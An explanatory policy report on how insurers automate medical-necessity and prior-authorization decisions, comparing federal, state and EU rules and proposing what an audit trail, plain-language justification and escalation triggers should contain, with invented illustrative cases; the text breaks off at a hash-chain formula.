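# Audit trails, plain-language justifications and escalation triggers in automated medical-necessity decisions

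## How insurers decide medical necessity and where automation enters

Health insurers in the United States cover a service only if it meets the standard of medical necessity, which means roughly that the patient needs it to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness and that it falls within the plan's benefits. The federal law governing Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, does not define the term, according to *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on the program. Insurers apply coverage criteria, which are written clinical rules for each service.

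The insurer's check against those criteria is called utilization review. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that it can happen while a patient is receiving care (concurrent review) or afterwards (retrospective review). Under prior authorization, the insurer pays for a service only if it approved the service beforehand. A decision to refuse a request, or to approve less than the doctor asked for, is called an adverse determination, or denial for short.

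Software has done part of medical-necessity review for years, and AI now does more of it. By the time a person looks at a request, a program may already have scored it, sorted it or summarized the medical record. Three safeguards could keep such decisions open to challenge. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of the inputs, software versions, outputs and human actions behind one decision. A plain-language justification is a statement of reasons the patient can understand and respond to. An escalation trigger is a condition that moves a case from automatic processing to a qualified person.

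### One request, from the doctor's office to an outside reviewer

In this hypothetical case, which follows real rules, a woman has had two months of low back pain that runs down one leg. Her doctor showed her some exercises and told her to take ibuprofen. She did both for seven weeks and is no better, so the doctor orders an MRI of her lumbar spine.

The office first has to find out whether her plan requires prior authorization for the scan, which varies by insurer. It also has to find out whom to ask, because insurers often hire another company to review expensive services. The biggest of these companies, eviCore, belongs to the insurer Cigna and works for more than 100 insurers, according to an October 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum.

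The office then sends the request with its notes. According to UnitedHealthcare's *Utilization Management Program Description (UMPD)* (2024), the insurer's intake staff record who the patient and doctor are, what the doctor is requesting, and whether the doctor and facility are in the plan's network. They build a case file and pass it to the right unit. They can also approve some services themselves on administrative grounds.

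The next step is to compare the request with the coverage criteria. Evolent (2025), another company that reviews requests for insurers, publishes criteria for this scan. An adult with back pain and no other warning signs generally qualifies for an MRI if at least six weeks of "conservative treatment" within the last six months have failed. Treatment counts as failed if the patient did not improve meaningfully, got worse, or had a documented medical reason for not taking part. It must combine an active treatment, such as physical therapy or supervised home exercise, with an inactive one, such as medication or a brace. Home exercise counts only if the record contains an exercise plan from a physician, physical therapist or chiropractor and a follow-up note on whether the patient completed it. A patient with new leg weakness or a new foot drop can have the scan without the six weeks of treatment.

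The woman arguably meets the six-week rule, but her chart does not show it. Her doctor wrote "stretching, ibuprofen, recheck" and nothing more.

eviCore (2023) tells doctors that a request goes through clinical decision support, then a nurse, then a physician. Each stage can settle the easy cases and pass on the rest. UnitedHealthcare's *UCSMM.06.15 Peer Clinical Review* (2022) allows only a "peer clinical reviewer" to deny a request on clinical grounds. This reviewer is a licensed professional who takes the cases that earlier screening did not approve. Contra Costa Health, a county health plan in California, likewise reserves medical-necessity denials for physicians and other licensed professionals competent in the clinical issue. The order of these stages is regular enough that Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, could program it into a simulated insurer for testing AI agents.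 The simulation has 29 possible case statuses and fixed rules about which may follow which.

The woman's doctor can also ask to speak to the insurer's doctor, in what the industry calls a peer-to-peer discussion. At UnitedHealthcare this can happen before or after a denial, and the reviewer or an alternate must be available within one business day. The insurer's doctor is normally the one who denied the request, so the call is more a chance to add facts than a fresh review. If the call does not change the outcome, the patient still has to file a separate appeal.

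The person who writes a denial letter may never have seen the case file. After a denial, the reviewer enters a principal reason in the system and support staff produce the notice. If the insurer has delegated the review, the reason may also pass between organizations. NMR, for example, reviews requests for other organizations and sends them its reasons, which they can use to explain the decision to patients and their doctors.

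The patient's next step is an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. If that fails, people with private coverage can request an external review by a body independent of the plan, an option that KFF traces to the Affordable Care Act. Medicaid and Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, have their own appeal systems.

### Administrative and medical-necessity denials

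MACPAC distinguishes administrative denials from denials where the request fails the plan's medical-necessity criteria. A denial is administrative when the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the network or the request is incomplete. An office can fix an incomplete request by sending what is missing, but it needs a clinical argument to contest a medical-necessity denial.

An insurer could treat the exercise plan missing from the MRI request as an incomplete submission and send the request back. It could also conclude from the same gap that the record does not establish six weeks of failed treatment, which is a finding about medical necessity. Cases like this are probably common, because eviCore told ProPublica that its most frequent reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information. The label matters because most of the rules that require a human reviewer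 apply to medical-necessity decisions, and an insurer has more freedom to automate decisions about incomplete submissions.

### If-then rules, predictions and language models

The oldest form of automation is a chain of if-then rules. For the MRI, the rules might approve the request if the record shows a new foot drop or six weeks of qualifying treatment without improvement, and otherwise send it to a nurse. In MACPAC's interviews, every state and health plan reported some automation, most often rules of this type.

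Such rules work well where the facts are simple. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, judged them more than adequate for cheaper diagnostic tests with clear indications, or for expensive drugs that a patient may have only after others have failed. They work poorly when a decision depends on timing, on how a patient responded to treatment or on a trend in test results. Even the MRI criteria are hard to apply as rules, because no standard field in a medical record holds "meaningful improvement", so somebody has to tick a box or software has to read the notes. A person can inspect the rules, but Lenert and colleagues point out that the ordering doctor does not always get to see the insurer's logic.

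Predictive models learn patterns from past cases and estimate an outcome for a new one. One kind estimates how likely a request is to be approved. Another estimates how long a patient will need care, such as the number of days in a nursing home after a hip fracture. An insurer can use that estimate in concurrent review to set the date when it expects to stop paying. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) note that medical records often lack facts such as whether a patient has support at home, which is a serious gap in a forecast of when the patient can go home. These models also give little indication of why they produced a given number, so patients have trouble challenging it.

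Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can pull facts out of a faxed record, condense a long file into a page or draft a letter. Doctors and patients use them too. MACPAC cites a case report in which a language model cut the time to write a letter requesting orthopedic surgery from 1–2 hours to 10 minutes.

The table sets out where each kind can enter. It draws mainly on MACPAC's inventory, with some uses from Mello and colleagues and KFF.

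| Step | If-then rules | Predictive models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the service | Check whether the plan requires authorization | Forecast the right care setting | Answer questions about long coverage manuals |
| Office submits the request | Check that the form is complete | | Extract facts from the record; draft the request |
| Insurer reviews it | Approve requests that match the criteria; flag possible fraud | Score the request; route it to a suitable reviewer | Turn notes and faxes into searchable data; summarize the file |
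| Insurer issues the decision | Return incomplete requests | | Draft the approval notice or the reasons for denial |
| Patient or doctor appeals | | Estimate which denials an appeal would overturn | Draft the appeal; summarize earlier reviewers' notes |

### Software that may approve or refer but not deny

Most insurers that automate these decisions let the software either approve a request or refer it to a person. This appeals to insurers because most requests are approved anyway, and software can approve them quickly. MACPAC cites a median of 29 seconds from one vendor's report. The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed said their tools never issue medical-necessity denials. One state's system does automatically reject requests for administrative reasons, and it then sends the provider the reason and an invitation to resubmit.

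Much of the evidence for this design comes from insurers and agencies describing their own practices. One patient advocate told MACPAC that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people. Even if every insurer follows the design faithfully, software can still influence who receives a denial, in at least four ways.

Automation chooses which requests a person will examine. Five former employees told ProPublica that eviCore's algorithm, which some insiders call "the dial", scores each request's chance of approval. The company sets a threshold, and nurses and doctors review any request that scores below it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of 1,000 requests score below 75%, and the reviewers deny 40 of them. If the company raises the threshold to 95%, another 300 requests go to review. These are stronger cases, but the reviewers still deny 30 of them.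 Denials rise from 40 to 70, even though the medical criteria and the doctors are the same and a doctor has signed every denial.

Those 30 extra denials could all be correct. Software that approves generously will let through some unnecessary scans that closer review would catch. Cigna, answering for eviCore, said the company uses algorithms only to speed up approvals and that the teams who build them work separately from the reviewers. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the volume of manual review did not appear to break any standard, though contracts that reward lower spending troubled him. The former employees spoke anonymously, but the effect does not depend on their account of the motive. Raising any threshold for automatic approval will increase denials if reviewers deny some of the additional requests they see.

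Software can also determine what the reviewer sees. Mello and colleagues worry that when a program assembles and summarizes the evidence, the reviewer starts with a preconceived idea of the right answer. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. If the woman's record mentioned a weak ankle on page 14 and the summary left it out, a careful doctor reading only the summary would apply the six-week rule to her even though she was exempt. Time pressure makes this mistake more likely. Gail Miller, a physician who worked at eviCore from 2018, told ProPublica that her supervisor expected at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-made summary, even if that gives up some of the time saved.

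Past denials can lead to new ones when a model is trained on an insurer's earlier decisions. The training treats those decisions as correct, including wrongful denials, so similar patients get low scores that send their cases to the same reviewers who denied the earlier ones.

Lastly, a language model may draft the reasons for a denial. A reviewer who signs a fluent draft adopts the model's explanation, which may not match why the reviewer denied coverage.

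### What a patient needs in order to contest a denial

To challenge a decision, a patient has to know that the insurer made one, why, what facts it relied on, and whom to ask for a review. Ordinary notices can fail to make several of these clear. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare sent an Ohio welder named Little John Cupp a letter refusing a heart catheter exam as "not medically necessary", and only a sentence in 8-point type revealed that eviCore had made the decision. Mello and colleagues attribute the small number of appeals partly to patients' difficulty understanding what insurers send them.

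A plain-language justification lets patients know that a decision was made, the reason for it and where to appeal. The phrase "not medically necessary" is almost useless to the woman with back pain. If the insurer instead wrote, "We found no written exercise plan and no follow-up note after six weeks," her doctor would know exactly what to send, and the dispute might end that afternoon.

A good audit trail records facts that a decision letter will not normally disclose, such as that a program scored the request at 93% against a threshold of 95%, or that the reviewer opened a summary but never the full record. Someone hearing an appeal could find both facts there. A regulator looking at thousands of cases might also notice that the threshold changed in March and denials rose in April.

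Escalation triggers prompt a second review before a denial, without the patient having to request it. The approve-or-refer design is already a broad trigger, since every request the software does not approve goes to a person. A narrower trigger might send any file that mentions new weakness directly to a physician, with the original notes attached. That would help the many patients who never appeal, provided the physician has time to read the notes.

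## Laws on automated coverage decisions and whom they protect

Whether the woman with back pain has a legal right to a human reviewer depends on who pays for her coverage. If she has a private Medicare plan, a federal rule requires a health professional to review a medical-necessity denial. If her employer bought a policy from an insurer, the answer depends on state law. If her employer pays its workers' medical bills itself, the state's AI law probably does not protect her, even though the same company may review her request with the same software.

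### Medicare and Medicaid

Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, has the most specific federal rules. A 2023 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which took effect in January 2024, allows plans to use AI and algorithms in coverage decisions, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). But plans must judge medical necessity on "the circumstances of each specific individual", and a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the result.

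In February 2024, CMS explained how this applies to software. According to MACPAC's summary of the guidance, a plan cannot deny coverage based on a prediction alone and must consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. If a model predicts that a patient will need 17 days in a nursing home, the plan cannot stop paying on day 17 just because of that prediction. CMS also told plans not to let AI change the coverage criteria over time or apply nonpublic internal criteria. It is less clear whether this restriction covers the threshold for automatic approval, which is not part of the criteria.

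In November 2024, CMS proposed going further by requiring plans to provide services equitably, whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The final rule of April 2025 left this requirement out, and CMS said it would keep considering whether to regulate.

Medicaid's rules are older and vaguer. Most of the relevant law concerns managed care, in which a state pays private plans to cover its residents. A federal regulation, 42 CFR 438.210(b)(3), requires "an individual" with appropriate expertise in the patient's needs to make any full or partial denial. MACPAC observes that "individual" implies a human being, but the regulation does not expressly prohibit software from denying a request. The people MACPAC interviewed did not regard the regulation as guidance on automation.

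Fee-for-service Medicaid, where the state pays doctors and hospitals directly, has no equivalent, and MACPAC could not tell whether every state has clinicians review its denials.

### MACPAC's four recommendations

MACPAC's commissioners voted 17–0 in May 2026 for four recommendations, which went to Congress in June. Two concern who makes the decision:

- CMS should issue guidance that "an individual" in the managed care regulation means a person with expertise, who must review and authorize every medical-necessity denial. The guidance should also state that automation alone may not deny care, that each denial must rest on the individual patient's needs, and that the existing rules on denials apply whether or not a plan used software.
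- CMS should amend the fee-for-service regulation, 42 CFR 440.230, to require the same kind of expert decision there.

These four measures would mostly put into writing what states and plans say they already do, so they would cost little and probably have a limited effect. The Congressional Budget Office expects none of them to affect direct federal spending on Medicaid. They would matter most to patients whose states do less than the states MACPAC interviewed, and to anyone who wants to hold a program to what it says it does.

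The other two recommendations are about finding out how plans use automation. No state that MACPAC interviewed had, or was planning, a way to collect data on the use and effects of automation in prior authorization. Some might notice automation only if denial rates changed sharply. MACPAC therefore wants CMS to show states how to monitor it through their existing oversight, such as on-site checks before a plan starts work, external quality reviews and annual reports. It also wants states to require plans by contract to disclose where they use automation and how they test and supervise it.

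This would be a real improvement, but it falls well short of an audit trail because it covers a plan's tools and not its individual decisions.

Some interviewees had reservations about federal rules. One state official said that an earlier CMS rule on prior authorization had already strained budgets and staff. A health plan argued that regulation might hold back the tools it needs to meet decision deadlines, which that rule shortened from 14 days to 7 for standard requests in managed care. The recommendations are not binding until CMS or a state acts on them.

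### What the state laws require

States regulate the policies that insurers sell to individuals and employers, and their insurance laws generally apply to Medicaid managed care too. MACPAC counted seven states with laws on automation in prior authorization at the end of 2025. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide for the insurance industry, lists seven states that passed laws in 2026 on AI in coverage decisions, along with narrower new laws in Indiana and Maryland. Several states appear on both lists. Counted once each, and including Connecticut, which only RISE Health lists, at least 14 states had such laws by mid-2026. Bills were then pending in Pennsylvania and Oklahoma, so the total may be higher by December.

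Five of the 2026 laws, those of Maryland, Washington, Indiana, Iowa and Alabama, are in force as of December 2026. Those of Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on January 1, 2027. A new Illinois law on billing takes effect in 2028.

The table compares eleven states. It draws on MACPAC, RISE Health, KFF and the law firm alert by Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*. A dash means none of these sources lists an AI-specific rule of that kind. Other insurance law may still impose a similar requirement, and it often requires denial notices to give reasons.

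| State and law | Date | Clinician's role in a denial | What patients learn | Records and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | In force January 2025 | Licensed clinician competent in the issue decides | Insurer's written review policies | State may inspect the tool; periodic accuracy checks |
| Illinois, HB 2472 | Passed July 2024 | Clinical peer decides (accounts differ) | – | – |
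| Arizona, HB 2175 | Passed May 2025 | Licensed provider reviews each denial | – | – |
| Maryland, HB 820 | Passed May 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | – | State may audit the tool; quarterly accuracy checks |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | Passed June 2025 | Physician or clinical peer decides | Whether the insurer uses AI | State may audit the system; annual denial data |
| Texas, SB 815 | Passed June 2025 | Software may not make the denial | – | State may inspect the system at any time |
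| Alabama, SB 63 | In force October 1, 2026 | – (AI must use the patient's own history) | – | Annual certification to the state |
| Indiana, HB 1271 | In force July 1, 2026 | Professional reviews the record before AI lowers a billing code | Reasons for denials, under a 2025 law | Denial statistics, under the 2025 law |
| Utah, SB 319 | January 1, 2027 | Reviewer uses independent medical judgment | Whether the insurer uses AI; denial statistics | Disclosure of AI use to the state |
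| Washington, SB 5395 | In force June 11, 2026 | Licensed professional decides | – | Periodic performance review; annual count of AI-aided denials |
| Georgia, SB 444 | January 1, 2027 | Licensed provider reviews and approves | – | – |

Legislators have concentrated on escalation, and nearly every state in the table requires a clinician to be involved before a request assessed by software is denied. The provisions on records mostly let a regulator examine the tool or require insurers to report totals. An inspector could examine the tool to learn how it scores MRI requests, but would need a record of the woman's case to learn whether the reviewer opened her file. Under a requirement added in 2026, Maryland insurers must tell the state whether AI played a part in their denials.

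Patients benefit least from these laws. A notice that "we use AI in reviewing requests" does not help the woman find out that her exercise plan is missing. Iowa's law, which is not in the table, is more useful to her because it requires a written explanation of a denial, including the criteria the insurer relied on.

The laws also differ in which automated tools they cover. MACPAC reports that California, Illinois and Texas include rules-based algorithms, while Arizona, Maryland and Nebraska cover only AI. An insurer that checks MRI requests with if-then rules might therefore be subject to the Texas law but not the Nebraska one. Several people told MACPAC that a broad definition could overregulate simple tools, but advocates for patients and providers favored one because badly written rules can lead to denials of care just as badly trained models can.

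Sources disagree about what Illinois law requires. MACPAC summarizes the statute as requiring a clinical peer, roughly a professional with qualifications comparable to the treating doctor's, to review appeals of automated denials. KFF reads it as allowing only a clinical peer to make the original medical-necessity denial. The difference matters a lot for patients who never appeal. KFF's reading is probably right, because elsewhere in the same chapter MACPAC counts Illinois among six states that require human review of every adverse decision.

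### How much the clinician has to do

In a 2025 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents the states' chief insurance regulators, 12% of companies selling individual major medical policies said they used AI to deny prior authorizations or were exploring it, and 68% said the same about approvals. Insurers commonly say that their software never denies care, which might make these laws seem unnecessary. The Kansas researchers who report the survey figures do not separate current use from exploration, so the figures do not show how often software denies a request without a person involved.

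The harder question is what a human reviewer must do for a denial to be lawful. Suppose the software compares a woman's chart with the criteria, finds no exercise plan and recommends a denial.

Several states prohibit insurers from using AI as the "sole basis" for denying care. On its own, this requirement is weak, because an insurer could argue that a nurse's glance at the screen provides a second basis. Nebraska, Iowa and Washington partly prevent this by also requiring a qualified professional to make the decision, though a physician who spends 20 seconds on the case arguably meets that requirement.

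Georgia's law allows AI to take part in decision-making, but a licensed provider must review and approve any denial. The statute, as quoted by Mondaq, requires a review "in which a clinical peer participates" and says that software may never "supersede the judgment of such clinical peer". This protects a reviewer who disagrees with the software. It would be hard to use against an insurer whose reviewer approves the software's recommendations out of habit, because the software has not overridden the reviewer's judgment.

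Utah's rule has the most demanding wording. From January 2027, reviewers there must base a denial on their own medical judgment, which Silverboard and colleagues describe as "separate from and not dictated by AI recommendations." The rule covers how the reviewer reaches the decision as well as who signs it, so a doctor could meet all of Georgia's requirements and still violate Utah's.

It will also be the hardest to enforce. If the software recommends a denial and the doctor denies, the file looks the same whether the doctor thought about the case or deferred to the software. An insurer could produce better evidence by having reviewers enter their own finding before they see the recommendation, and by recording the time of each step. Neither Silverboard and colleagues nor RISE Health mentions such a requirement in the Utah law.

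Texas avoids some of this by prohibiting software from making an adverse determination at all, but it allows AI for administrative support. If summarizing the medical record counts as administrative support, the software can influence a doctor's denial, which is what worried Mello and colleagues.

### The gap that ERISA leaves

These state laws do little for most Americans with employer coverage. Some employers buy a policy from an insurer, which bears the cost of care. Others are self-funded, meaning they pay claims with their own money and hire an insurer only to run the plan. KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans.

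ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, overrides, or "preempts," state laws that "relate to" such plans. States can still regulate the insurance policies that employers buy, but ERISA exempts private employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance law. KFF expects it to preempt state laws on AI in claims review for those plans as well. A state's law could then protect a patient whose employer buys insurance but not one in a self-funded plan, even if the same insurer used the same software to refuse both patients the same scan.

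Federal law gives people in self-funded plans some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, and they can also seek external review. But the Department of Labor has not explained what "full and fair" means when an insurer uses AI. ERISA also requires employers to act in their workers' interest and to monitor the companies they hire, but KFF reports that workers have so far failed to advance lawsuits over this duty in health plans. The department once sued a large plan administrator for denying claims in bulk without individual review, and the case ended in a settlement. Many insurers pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but the pledge is voluntary.

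In an article due out in 2027, law professor Jennifer Oliva proposes that states avoid ERISA preemption by regulating the software as a product instead of regulating the health plan. As Monahan (2026) explains in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*, the proposal relies on the principle that ERISA does not displace laws of general application just because a benefit plan buys something they cover. States already regulate the pharmacies and tax the insurers that serve such plans. Oliva argues that if a state can set safety standards for other products these plans use, it can set them for a coverage algorithm.

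Her model statute borrows from the federal review of high-risk medical devices. A vendor would have to validate an algorithm before anyone used it, monitor it afterwards, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. A new state office staffed by data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would enforce the law, and patients could sue. The vendor would bear these duties, so an algorithm would have to meet the same standards in every kind of plan.

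Monahan finds this "extremely clever", and it is the most developed answer to the problem. Oliva concedes that ERISA case law is unpredictable and that courts could rule against the proposal. If they did, she says, the statute would still cover Medicaid plans, Medicare Advantage, government and church plans, and insured employer plans. This fallback is limited because it excludes the self-funded plans that the proposal was meant to reach. RISE Health also notes that Medicare Advantage is subject to federal rules, so a state might face a separate legal dispute over those plans.

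The product argument seems strongest when an outside vendor sells the same tool to many insurers. It is weaker when an insurer writes its own software, because regulating that software starts to look like regulating how the insurer handles claims. Another objection is that mandatory testing would discourage innovation. Oliva replies that keeping clinically unsound algorithms off the market would count as a success. She is right about unsound algorithms, but testing costs could also keep out a small company with a sound one.

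### The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

ERISA has preempted some state laws for decades. Since 2025, the Trump administration has sought a broader preemption aimed at state AI laws in general. Republicans in Congress tried and failed that year to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into the budget law.

President Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that fifty different sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked for draft legislation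 that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order named exceptions for laws on child safety, data centers and a state's own use of AI, but not for laws on insurance.

The complaint about differing rules has some support in health insurance. Plans and software vendors told MACPAC that approval processes vary by state and take a lot of time and money to navigate. Requiring a doctor to decide on denials is a modest burden by comparison, because it does not oblige anyone to change an AI model. Disclosure rules such as Nebraska's and Utah's may be more open to challenge. The order singles out laws that require companies to disclose information in a way that would violate the Constitution, and an insurer or the task force might make that argument against these rules.

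Insurance regulators objected within days. The NAIC's *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners on AI Executive Order* (2025) warned that the order could stop states from addressing risks in claims processing and could unsettle rules for ordinary analytical tools that don't use AI. It asked the administration at least to affirm that states may regulate AI in insurance. Hilton's *Legislators 'greatly disturbed' by Trump order hijacking oversight of AI* reported that state legislators who work on insurance were "greatly disturbed".

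The regulators' main legal defense is the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law that leaves insurance regulation to the states. Under the act, a federal law can override a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance only if the federal law "specifically relates to the business of insurance." The NAIC argues that a general federal moratorium on AI laws would therefore give way to state insurance laws, a result it calls reverse preemption, though it expects a period of legal ambiguity before courts settle the question. Birrane (2025), in *What Trump Order Limiting State AI Regs Means For Insurers*, likewise expected the order to have little effect on state rules confined to AI in insurance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) wrote in July that the order "does not (and cannot) preempt state law."

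Congress could overcome this defense by writing a statute that names insurance. A state's general AI law, which covers employers and landlords along with insurers, would have a weaker claim to protection than a law on utilization review.

Patient advocates agree that a president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, but they worry about what states will do under pressure. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* predicted that fear of lawsuits might lead states to retreat or pass weaker laws. It cited Colorado's broad AI act, which would have given people a right to appeal AI-generated health care decisions. The executive order had criticized that act, and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had repealed it by July 2026.

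States have not retreated on utilization review. The 2026 laws of Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Maryland, Utah and Washington all date from March to May, after the order, and Colorado passed a law on AI in utilization review the same year. Even so, some of these laws might have been stronger without the threat.

The White House published its proposals for legislation on March 20, 2026. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) reports that the four-page framework asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while preserving states' general police powers. KFF adds that states could still enforce general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. The framework leaves Congress to decide whether a law about AI in prior authorization is an undue burden or a consumer protection. Also on March 20, House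 Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order.

Later drafts in Congress have focused on the companies that build AI. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That would not seem to cover laws on how insurers use finished models. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models that would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that no text was public, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether the bill would override state insurance laws too. For now, insurers still have to follow the state laws.

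### The European Union

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in application since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation, but under the first two the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The EU's newer AI Act adds duties for organizations that use "high-risk" systems. In *The EU AI Act*, written for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain that these organizations must keep logs, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and on request give those affected a clear explanation of the AI's role. The Act therefore comes close to requiring all three safeguards. Its high-risk list includes public bodies'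 decisions on eligibility for health care, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but a private insurer's refusal of a particular treatment does not clearly fit either category. Dennstädt and colleagues say the high-risk duties become enforceable in August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses on this list, so the August date should be checked against the amended timetable.

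## Audit trails: what a decision record must contain

The software inspections and yearly totals that state laws provide for cannot show why a particular patient received a denial. The patient's medical file can't either, because it contains what the doctor wrote but no record of what the insurer's software and staff did with it.

*Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions* (Patrick and Adamala, 2025), a policy memo to Congress, proposes amending ERISA to require "audit-ready logging" when a tool influences a coverage decision. The requirement would cover if-then rules as well as AI, and would apply even when a person made the final decision. It would also cover the self-funded plans that state laws miss. But the memo does not specify what a log must contain, and an insurer could satisfy a bare logging requirement with a time stamp and a signature.

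### The fields of a usable record

A decision record must contain enough information for an outsider to retrace the review from the arrival of the fax to the end of the appeal. The fields below follow from those steps.

| Field | What it holds | What nobody can check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents received | Every page, with its time of arrival | Whether the doctor's office left something out or the insurer overlooked it |
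| Extracted facts | Each fact that software or staff took from the file, with its source page | Whether the software misread or missed something |
| Coverage criteria | The version in force and the rule that the request failed | Whether the insurer applied the right rule |
| Software | Versions of the model and prompt, settings, approval threshold | Whether a change in the software explains a change in decisions |
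| Output | Score, recommendation, stated confidence | Whether the reviewer followed the software or departed from it |
| Reviewer's view | A copy of the screen and a list of the pages opened | Whether the reviewer saw the evidence |
| Time spent | Start and end of each step | Whether the reviewer had time to read the file |
| Changes | Edits to the facts, the recommendation or the draft letter | Whether anyone corrected the software |
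| Final reason | The reviewer's name, license and reason for the decision | Whether the letter gives the reviewer's actual stated reason |
| Appeal result | New documents, outcome, reason for any reversal | Whether the first decision was wrong or the evidence changed |

The software field needs more than the model's name. According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told state regulators in August 2026 that a modern system may also include the prompt, the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. He cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models got 59% better at simulated cyberattacks, without retraining, when the testers raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.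 An insurer that cut the budget for reading each medical file could presumably get worse summaries from the same model, and a log with only the model's name would not show the change.

### A worked record

In this invented case, a 58-year-old man with back pain needs approval for an MRI. His insurer applies the same six-week rule as Evolent, under which physical therapy counts as active treatment.

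| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| March 3, 9:14 a.m. | Fax arrives, 34 pages |
| 9:15 a.m. | Software reads 31 pages and recovers no text from pages 27–29 |
| 9:15 a.m. | Extracted facts: back pain for four months (page 3); naproxen for eight weeks without relief (page 6); active treatment, "none found" |
| 9:16 a.m. | Lumbar MRI criteria, version 2026.1; failed rule: active treatment. Model version 4.2, prompt version 17 |
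| 9:16 a.m. | Predicted chance of approval 41%, threshold 95%; request goes to a nurse |
| March 4, 10:02 a.m. | Nurse views the summary for 70 seconds, opens no source pages, refers the case to a physician |
| 2:31 p.m. | Physician views the summary and draft reason for 110 seconds, opens no source pages, changes nothing, denies |
| 2:33 p.m. | Final reason: "No physical therapy or supervised exercise documented" |
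| March 20 | Appeal arrives with a physical therapist's discharge note |
| March 27 | A second physician approves the scan. Reason for reversal: "New information received" |

The therapy note was already on page 28 of the original fax. It describes nine visits between November 24 and January 16, with no meaningful improvement. That is seven and a half weeks of therapy, so the man met the criteria on the day his request arrived. Anyone who saw only the denial letter and the appeal result would conclude that the doctor's office forgot the note and sent it later.

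The error started at 9:15, when the software failed to read three pages and reported that it had found no active treatment. By the next afternoon, "none found" had become "none documented", which is a claim about the whole record, including the pages the software couldn't read. The saved copy of the physician's screen would help assign responsibility. If the summary included a warning about unreadable pages, the physician ignored it. If it didn't, the insurer needs to fix the summary, because every other reviewer who uses it could make the same mistake.

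The last entry is wrong too. Coding the reversal as "new information" attributes it to an omission by the doctor's office, so the insurer has no reason to look for its own error. eviCore may well be right that most of its denials result from missing information, but only records that include the original pages could show how often that information had already been submitted.

### One case, many cases and proof of compliance

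Reconstructing the man's case requires every field in the record, including the scanned pages. An analyst looking for patterns needs less information about each patient, but needs it for every request, including approved ones, and in the same coded form. Suppose the insurer denied 18% of the MRI requests that contained an unreadable page and 6% of the rest. That difference would suggest a problem with the scanning software, even if no one had appealed. But patients with complicated histories may have both longer faxes and weaker requests, so the analyst would still have to read the pages from a sample of requests to determine whether the software was at fault.

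Coded records could also help fill a larger gap in the evidence. According to MACPAC, no study has compared rates of denials or wrongful denials with and without automation. Researchers cannot make that comparison unless insurers record which requests software handled and what it did with them.

Proving compliance requires much less. An insurer has to show only that a licensed physician made the denial and that the notice went out on time. The man's record meets both requirements, even though the denial was wrong. Regulators therefore have good reason to specify the fields themselves, because an insurer that designs its log around compliance will keep the signature and the date but may not record whether the physician opened any source pages.

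Imsirovic suggested that a better test of human oversight is to ask a company for an example of a person challenging the system's result, changing it or stopping the process. He called a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to change.

### Tamper-evidence, retention and privacy

The insurer writes the record and may also be the party it embarrasses, so an outsider needs a way to detect later edits. One common method is a hash chain. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of text, and changing a single character produces a completely different code. The code for entry *n* depends on its own text and on the code before it:

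*h*ₙ = H(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

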